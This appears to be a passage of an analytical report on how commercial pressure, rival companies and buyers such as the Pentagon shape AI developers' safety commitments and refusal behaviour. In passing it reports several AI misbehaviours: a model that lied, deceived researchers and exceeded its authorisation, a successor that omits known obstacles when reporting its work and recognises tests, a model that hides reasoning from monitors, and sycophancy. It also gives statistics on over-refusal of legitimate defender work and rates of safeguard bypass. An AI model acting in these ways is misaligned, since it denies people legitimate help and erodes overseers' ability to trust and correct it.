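The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025), but it does not oblige OpenAI to loosen its safeguards. A capable open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, whose safeguards users can easily bypass, might already meet the clause's first test in cybersecurity. Even so, OpenAI still requires organisations to register before they use its most cyber-capable models. In August 2026 the company announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may no longer apply in this form.

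### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as models approached danger thresholds. Some of the four companies cited conditions about competitors. The retreat is therefore an industry pattern, but this finding doesn't establish that Google DeepMind and Meta both have a clause like OpenAI's.

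A company can also avoid its own rule without mentioning rivals. Gallagher of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, gives an example from xAI. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

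OpenAI also relied on interpretation. In February 2026 it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. On a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, that rating required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told Gallagher's group that its existing risk evaluations covered the new version, then added that it had run more evaluations.

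Gallagher concludes that companies do not keep their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. The examples support this to some extent, but her group looks for violations, so it is less likely to report cases where a company complied. The examples also show that a policy without a clause about rivals offers little protection if the company alone interprets it.

### The AI Safety Index

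The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes its index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a questionnaire that five of them answered. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert weighted as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

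| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- |
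| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

Anthropic ranked first in the index despite dropping its pledge, largely because of its transparency, research and governance. The index therefore doesn't measure whether a company kept its promises, and a company that promised a lot and withdrew part of it can score above one that promised nothing. The institute still urged Anthropic to restore the pledge, and reviewers described the general weakening of commitments as a "moving goalpost".

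Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score of 2.28 was 0.02 below the minimum for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven experts agreed.

The institute's aims may also affect the result. Its president, Max Tegmark, has long warned of the dangers of unregulated AI, and the institute gives companies credit for answering its questionnaire. Its finding about the pause pledges is easier to trust than its grades, since anyone can compare the old and new policies.

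The index also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other companies stopping too, under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first. Companies could take this position because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or because they expect the conditions never to be met.

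### Competition or a lesson learnt

In July 2024 the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that "RSPs on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." They reasoned that developers need enormous sums to train leading models, and that the investors and computing companies providing the money will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. They argued that even a company founded out of concern for safety would come under pressure to maximise profit.

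Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unconditionally. Hermle and Leicht were right about the direction of the change but less accurate on the details. Anthropic dropped the pledge before it ever required a pause, rather than once it became inconvenient, and kept its filters for biological weapons. Kaplan and Karnofsky also mentioned rivals, not investors, although a company under pressure from its investors might not say so publicly.

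Anthropic's preferred explanation is that it learnt how little one company can achieve by pausing alone. The measures it kept are consistent with this. Filters on its own products prevent some misuse whatever other companies do, and a delay achieves most when the company has a clear lead or every rival is careful. A company that cared only about sales would more likely have loosened the filters, which affect paying customers every day, than a pledge to pause that had never taken effect.

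Anthropic had already considered the point about rivals in 2023 and decided not to let other companies' models lower its standards. By 2026, its view of governments and of its own tests had changed, and the pledge was closer to requiring a sacrifice. In Gan's economic model of a race between developers, restraint by one developer still made a catastrophe less likely, though by much less than a common rule would. Anthropic would object that Gan's model leaves out the safety research a developer can no longer do once it falls behind.

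Politics may also have contributed. Engadget links the timing of the policy change to the Pentagon's pressure campaign against Anthropic. However, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that in the same dispute the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. That refusal makes it less likely that Anthropic rewrote its policy simply to satisfy the Pentagon.

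Competition probably caused much of the change, because the lesson Anthropic describes is that one company's pause achieves little, mainly because its rivals continue. But the competition in these accounts is a race to build more capable models. Neither Kaplan nor Karnofsky spoke of customers leaving because a model refused their requests. The episode therefore supports the argument of Askell and colleagues about speed much better than it supports the argument about refusals.

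### Why a weaker policy need not mean fewer refusals

A company can drop a promise to pause without changing how its models answer users. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, covers only catastrophic risks, while a separate usage policy covers fraud, hateful behaviour and other ordinary misuse, where most refusals presumably occur.

Even for biological weapons, the policy lets the company choose between training and other safeguards. Version 2.2's basic requirements included training models to refuse harmful requests. For the weapons that people with basic training might make, the plan in version 3.4 lists filters, access controls for trusted users, security measures and attempts to break the safeguards. The list is not exhaustive, and Anthropic may well train its models to refuse as much as before. But it could train them to refuse less and still keep this promise if the filters worked.

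Anthropic's products have not followed its policy so far. Within months of version 3.0 of the policy, *RefusalBench* recorded a sharp rise in refusals with Claude Opus 4.7. The safety index's results across companies are similarly mixed. Four of its nine "current harms" indicators test how models behave, and the others cover matters such as privacy and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have published no safety framework, did better on current harms than Meta, which has one. xAI failed overall, although its Grok 4.20 was the best model in *RefusalBench* at telling dangerous biology requests from harmless ones.

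OpenAI's clause is more relevant to refusals than a pledge to pause is, because it concerns the safeguards on models people can use. If the rewritten framework still includes the promise to announce any adjustment, researchers would know when OpenAI loosened its requirements because of a rival. They could then test OpenAI's models from before and after that date on the same dangerous requests, with and without the filters.

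## Product decisions under commercial pressure

A developer's written policy leaves it much freedom over how its products behave. In each case below, a company stood to gain by loosening a product's restrictions or to lose by tightening them. Most of the cases involve more than whether a model refuses requests, and in the longest one the pressure came from a single customer, the US military.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

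ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings cost OpenAI almost nothing to collect and come from customers it wants to keep, so it had a commercial reason to train on them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The training for this update included an extra reward based on the ratings. The new version flattered people, praised bad ideas and encouraged users who were angry or about to do something rash.

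OpenAI published an explanation a week later. It believed that the extra reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated tests, and the few users who tried it before launch had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and followed the users' judgement. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, and promised that concerns about behaviour could block future launches even when test results and user feedback were good.

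Many users remained attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. It then kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

The episode is good evidence for one step in the argument about competition, because customers' approval changed the model's weights even though nobody at OpenAI meant to make the model worse. But the harm fell on the users themselves, who noticed and complained, whereas users have no reason to complain about a model that helps them commit fraud.

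### Sexual images of real people

xAI has marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. In late December 2025 X, the social network that belongs to xAI, let users ask Grok to edit pictures that other people had posted. Many asked it to strip women down to bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children, and Grok posted the results in public. xAI never said that it allowed this to win customers, so the commercial motive is an inference from how it sells the product.

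On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

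The reversal was incomplete, because Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised pictures of people after the change, even when they told it that those people did not consent. The people in the pictures were neither buyers nor sellers, as in Bengio and colleagues' example of a harm not included in a product's price. xAI made its main change only after governments had begun to act.

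### Adult content in ChatGPT

In August 2025 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to name a decision he had made that was good for the world but bad for winning. He said OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for age-verified adults from December. He presented this as treating adults like adults, but his earlier answer suggests he also knew sexual content would increase use.

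OpenAI postponed the feature to early 2026, then put it on hold indefinitely in March. The Financial Times reported that employees and investors had raised concerns. The feature's commercial appeal had been enough for OpenAI to announce it, but not to release it by March.

The plan's safety depended mainly on its age checks, a system-level safeguard that would have been harder to get right than training the model to refuse less. If the checks worked, the plan would mostly have removed over-refusal, since adults would have got fiction they asked for with little harm to anyone else. If the checks failed, children would have got it too.

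### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

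Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes most of the following dates from a later court opinion.

- In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
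- On 27 February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement shortly afterwards.
- On 3 March Hegseth made the formal determination.
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the label let the government forbid contractors and subcontractors to use Anthropic's products. An ordinary customer has no such power over other customers. In the inequality *r* > *s* × *h*, the Pentagon had raised *r*, the revenue that Anthropic would lose by refusing, from one contract to a share of its business with the whole defence industry. Anthropic estimates the loss at billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*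 (2026).

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three uses the company prohibits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely resemble the limits Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

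Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'* quotes the company's description of several layers of protection. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards, runs the models in the cloud, involves employees with security clearance in the work, and has legal protections in the contract. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

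The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's limits just after rejecting Anthropic's because OpenAI's only repeat what the law already forbids. Altman wrote in his announcement, quoted by The Intercept (2026), that the Pentagon agreed with the principles and "reflects them in law and policy". Limits of that kind would be compatible with a demand for every lawful use. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed more.

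Critics doubted that OpenAI's limits would bind the Pentagon. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about domestic surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept complained that OpenAI had given the public no proof. In published answers reproduced in drew337494's *Perfectly Transparent*, OpenAI says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so a later change in the law would not widen what the military may do. That would guard against looser laws in future, but it would not prevent surveillance that is already legal.

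OpenAI published amendments to the agreement on 2 March, three days after announcing it. Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell whether its terms are looser than Anthropic's or only worded more acceptably. But the episode does show how quickly a buyer may find another willing supplier. Anthropic's refusal protected people from the two uses only to the extent that OpenAI's terms, and those of any other supplier, protected them too.

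The Pentagon took longer to stop using Claude than to sign with a second supplier. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The models were evidently still not easy to replace in systems that already relied on them.

### What the courts decided

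The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic under the first law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system. She found no sound basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

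On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it. The majority held that the law did not require hostile intent. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety.

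The court's majority concluded that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had offered evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation under its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for officials to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation.

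Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not among the risks that justify excluding a supplier. A supplier that announces its limits in advance is easier to plan around than one whose model refuses unexpectedly. But the majority's concern has some basis, because a refusal that would only annoy an office worker could endanger a soldier.

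If the majority's reading stands, any company that sells models to the Pentagon has a reason to remove refusals from the version it sells there. There are signs that this was already happening. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the government cited, but does not say how. OpenAI alleged in a statement that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails", though it had an interest in saying so. The most direct sign of customer pressure reducing a model's refusals may be those few requests at one agency, which drew far less attention than the argument over autonomous weapons.

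The dispute was still unsettled in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Judge Lin's order against the first designation remains in force.

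On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out things the department needed, including battlefield management and weapons development. That list goes well beyond the two prohibitions in the court's account.

Anthropic had begun trading on the Nasdaq the day before, after raising $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a listing. The original Pentagon contract was worth about 0.25% of that sum. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, though they lost much of that gain by the next morning. A company can evidently defy a very large customer and keep investors' confidence. A smaller company, or one that depended on defence work, might have had to give in.

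### Hacking requests and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also had customers who wanted fewer refusals. Security professionals look for software flaws to fix, and their requests can closely resemble an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In August 2026 OpenAI responded by expanding Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for more advanced work.

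Selective access of this kind lets a developer serve its customers with less risk of helping criminals. The expected harm, *h*, is much lower when the developer has checked who is asking. OpenAI can then answer a paying defender's question and refuse the same question from someone it hasn't checked.

GPT-6 Astra made the choice harder. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classed it as the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

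- find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general goal.

Astra met the standard in tests by experts. It broke through a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. In another test, OpenAI gave it 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

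OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It had previously concentrated on filters, but for Astra it also put more work into training the model itself. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past the safeguards, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of about four fifths. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, though filters and monitoring might catch some of these attempts.

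The public version of OpenAI's Astra model helps users review and patch code but refuses tasks such as building a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. OpenAI warned that these protections would create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security. Another safeguard, a monitor that stops the model's own unauthorised actions, added significant computing costs.

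Paying customers had complained about refusals, and OpenAI made its flagship model's training stricter on exactly those subjects, which is close to the opposite of what the argument about competition predicts. OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that on other subjects Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which in effect wanted the public's permission to release a dangerous model. The overview also reports a less flattering result, that Astra can hide more from the systems that monitor its written reasoning.

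OpenAI had strong reasons to be cautious besides concern for strangers. In July its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and another break-in that investigators could trace to its newest model would have badly damaged the company. The share of harm that comes back to the developer, *s*, was therefore probably higher than usual.

The restriction has lasted so far. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November with lower prices and stricter cyber safeguards, which it said might interfere with some security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Competition may have led OpenAI to cut prices here rather than weaken safeguards. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer reduced refusals only to the smaller group it had separately approved for Daybreak Red.

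OpenAI says in its technical report on its new models that it adjusted their refusal boundaries after finding that the models had become easier to trick (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Refusals can therefore weaken between versions without anyone wanting them to, and a company in a hurry could leave them that way.

### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.2 exists partly because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The commercial case for release was strong. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, however, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had set.

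OpenAI's explanation was milder. It said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Around the same time, the company paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

The cancellation was a real but limited sacrifice for OpenAI. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released the replacement nearly two months after the cancellation, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. At the launch, OpenAI advertised that the new model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

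It is unclear how far the replacement, GPT-6.2, fixed the problems. OpenAI reported that it was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This closely resembles one of the faults that led the company to reject GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

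The cancellation is weak evidence about refusals. A customer who uses a model to manage files or write software is harmed directly if it lies about the work or opens applications without permission. A product that did this might have sold badly, and its failures would have been easy to blame on OpenAI. Tsoy's economic model, in which firms invest in safety because accidents cost them money, describes this situation well.

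Meta offers a weaker example. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned this while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself. He did not say in that statement what Meta had found, or whether it lost any customers because of the delay.

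### Does the kind of harm matter?

Companies may loosen safety restrictions where the harm is diffuse but keep them where it is grave, visible or easy to trace to the seller. The pattern is less clear when each of these properties is considered separately.

| Decision | Who would bear the harm | Could outsiders trace it to the seller? | Company's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users | Yes, from screenshots | Release |
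| Grok's images | People in the pictures | Yes, Grok posted them itself | Release |
| Erotica in ChatGPT | Mainly minors who got past the age check | Sometimes, if a parent found out | Announce, then hold |
| Military use of Claude | People under surveillance or attack | Rarely, because much of the work is secret | Refuse |
| Attacks built with GPT-6 Astra | Owners and users of computer systems | Possibly, from account records | Restrict |
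| GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised actions | Customers and outsiders | Usually | Hold back |

How easily outsiders can trace a harm to an AI model seems to affect how soon its developer reverses a decision, but it does not predict the initial decision. xAI released Grok's image feature even though anyone could see that Grok had made the pictures, while Anthropic refused military uses that outsiders could rarely have connected with Claude. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update within three days, and xAI restricted Grok within weeks. Both products might have stayed unchanged for much longer if the same harms had been scattered across private conversations.

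The size of the worst single incident fits the first choices better. Companies held back when a failure could have led to a large cyberattack or helped to kill people, and were quicker to loosen restrictions when each failure hurt one person at a time. A company can correct a product after a hundred such injuries and expect to survive, but it may not survive one catastrophe. Even so, Grok's many pictures did serious harm to the people in them.

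Six decisions are too few to distinguish this explanation from others. Four of them are OpenAI's, and the most damaging release came from xAI, which has also been more permissive than OpenAI about contentious speech. The company's character may therefore matter more than the kind of harm. Timing may also matter, because OpenAI's two acts of restraint both came within about two months of the break-in at Hugging Face. Its caution might weaken after a year without an incident, even if the danger had not changed.

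The military case also only partly fits the pattern. Anthropic held back from a grave harm, but OpenAI took the business, with limits whose force is uncertain. So whether restraint is more common in such cases depends on whether we count companies or the uses that go ahead.

### Changes that leave no record

The flattery and the pictures became public through a scandal, the Pentagon's demands through a lawsuit, and most of the companies' restraint through their own announcements. If a developer slightly relaxes its safety training before a routine release, neither the developer nor the customers who now get answers the old model refused have a reason to draw attention to the change. SpeechMap learned that xAI had rewritten Grok 4 Fast's instructions only because someone at xAI asked for a new test.

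If journalists are more likely to discover visible harm than diffuse harm, the known cases can show the reverse of the true pattern. In a hypothetical year, developers loosen 80 restrictions where the harm is diffuse and 20 where it is visible. If journalists discover 4 of the first kind and 15 of the second, visible harm accounts for 79% of the known cases but only 20% of all cases. A reader of the news would wrongly conclude that companies mostly loosen restrictions where the harm is visible.

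Evidence of restraint is also incomplete. A company that considers loosening a model and decides against it usually leaves the product as it was, so outsiders can't see that it considered the change. A company can also cancel a model that would have sold badly and say it did so for safety. Internal records would settle many of these questions, because they would contain the options a company rejected, its estimates of lost sales and the name of whoever made the decision. The GPT-4o account is the closest any of these companies has come to publishing such a record voluntarily, and OpenAI wrote it only after users had seen the result.

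## Buyers, courts and regulators that reward restraint

Developers don't publish their estimates of lost sales, but Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, now publish their revenue because both have sold shares to the public. Anthropic's models are among the strictest on contentious speech and biology, and xAI's are among the most permissive on speech. If customers paid mainly for compliance, xAI should be gaining on Anthropic, but the accounts show no sign of that. Courts, insurers and regulators can also make refusing worthwhile by making it expensive to comply with harmful requests, although they do so much more for some harms than for others.

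### What the two companies earn

Anthropic usually reports run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. By its own figures, this rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. It had reached about $81 billion by October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

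xAI's revenue is harder to determine because SpaceX combines it with that of other businesses. SpaceX's AI segment brought in $7.56 billion in the same quarter, up from $813 million, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports that most of this came from renting out computing capacity. The rest of the segment, which includes Grok and the social network X, must therefore have brought in less than $3.8 billion, under a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

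Anthropic is also one of the companies renting that capacity. It has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Once all the capacity is ready, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is more than the third-quarter revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now has a large financial interest in the success of a stricter rival.

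### Why the growth says little about refusals

These figures refute the strong form of the argument, in which customers abandon a model because it refuses some requests. They are consistent with a weaker form, in which refusals lose a developer some sales but its other strengths win it more.

Anthropic's main strength is probably coding. Small (2026) reports in *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* that Bloomberg's sources attributed the company's growth early in 2026 to demand for its models and products, including its programming tool Claude Code. A June 2026 survey of American users found that Claude handled a third of coding tasks, although its overall share was only 7%. Someone who maintains payroll software can work for months without asking for anything that a safety policy forbids. Anthropic can therefore be strict about viruses while losing almost no business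 in the market where it does best.

A moderate loss would also be invisible in figures that grow this fast. If refusals cost Anthropic 3% of its sales, for example, its run rate in October would have been about $83.5 billion without them, instead of $81 billion. The extra $2.5 billion a year would still be a strong reason to refuse less.

Anthropic's report on its existing customers has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how many left. Rijo reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means that a group of customers was spending about nine times what the same group had spent a year earlier. The measure normally counts customers who left as spending nothing. If ten customers had spent equal amounts, and nine then left while the tenth increased its spending ninetyfold, the figure would also be 900%.

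Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', but also mentions data retention problems. Users disliked several of its releases, including Opus 4.7, which refused far more harmless biology requests than its predecessor. Refusals may have contributed to that dislike, but thezvi does not list them as a cause.

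Price competition is easier to see in the accounts. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or 3.5% of its third-quarter sales. Nolan suggests rivals' price cuts may be responsible.

### What users trust and what they would pay for

The survey with the coding figure covered 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants and was weighted to represent all such users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them and Gemini for 25%. People tended to choose an assistant by task, which let smaller companies do well in particular kinds of work.

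Among people who used both Claude and another assistant, Claude ranked as more trustworthy in every comparison. It also had by far the largest gap between its users' opinion of it and everyone else's. Using Claude may create trust, or people who already trust Anthropic may be more likely to try it. Either way, a strict model can earn its users' trust, which is evidence against the idea that refusals drive them away.

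The survey also included a choice experiment, which used people's choices between products to estimate how much they would pay for different ways of handling their data. These users put the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human staff from reading their conversations. They valued privacy more for sensitive tasks. Nearly all of them worried about privacy, but whether they acted to protect it depended on whether they knew how.

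None of this measures safety in the sense relevant here. Privacy protects the paying customer, and a trustworthy assistant is one that serves its user well. Someone could rank Claude first for both privacy and trustworthiness and still want it to help with a fraud. Privacy can even conflict with safety, because developers have people review suspicious conversations to detect misuse. A company that sold complete privacy from its staff would give customers what they value most but lose this system-level safeguard.

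### What business buyers look for

Anthropic earns more from business customers than from individual subscribers. In the twelve months to the end of September, more than 1,900 customers each spent over $1 million. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two customers together account for about a fifth of revenue, and that many people believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft. If so, SpaceX, which owns one of the most permissive AI developers, is a major customer of Anthropic, one of the strictest.

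Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the analyst firm's own survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Respondents most often judged success by productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%). Futurum adds that buyers increasingly care about reliability and security. Security here normally means protecting the buyer's data and systems, so this concern is little evidence of whether buyers want a model to refuse requests that would harm a stranger.

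Payment records avoid some of the problems of surveys. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. The data presumably cover only companies that use Ramp, and they don't show why customers chose Anthropic.

Business customers who talk about leaving cite price. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential". Such switching could weaken protection even if no customer objects to refusals. DeepSeek's models, for example, are very cheap and refuse very little, so a company that moves to one to save money also gets a more permissive model. Over time, permissive models could gain market share even if every strict developer stayed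 just as strict.

### Professionals whose requests are refused

Some customers have a direct complaint about refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a Scale AI study of 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, and models refused 12.2% of them outright.

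| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

An average refusal rate of 12.2% is a serious obstacle for a defender who has to make many requests in a hurry. If refusals were independent, a defender who made ten requests would have a 73% chance of being refused at least once. In practice, refusals cluster in particular tasks, so some defenders would be refused repeatedly and others not at all.

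Scale's researchers found that vocabulary mattered most in whether models refused a request. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the task was plainly defensive. Stating that the work was authorised didn't help. When the researchers removed such statements from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

That last result is hard to interpret. If the model had refused all these requests, the starting rate should have been 100%, so the 21.8% probably comes from running them again or from a wider set, but Campbell's article doesn't explain which. Rewriting a request can also change more than one thing about it, and the students in the contest may word their requests differently from experienced professionals.

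Campbell infers that models treat a claim of authorisation as confirmation that a task is dangerous. Anyone can type that claim, and attackers have more reason to do so than defenders. If 60% of attackers and 20% of defenders say they are authorised, the claim triples the odds that the person is an attacker. A model with no other way to check could reasonably treat the claim as grounds for suspicion, though this is unfair to the honest students.

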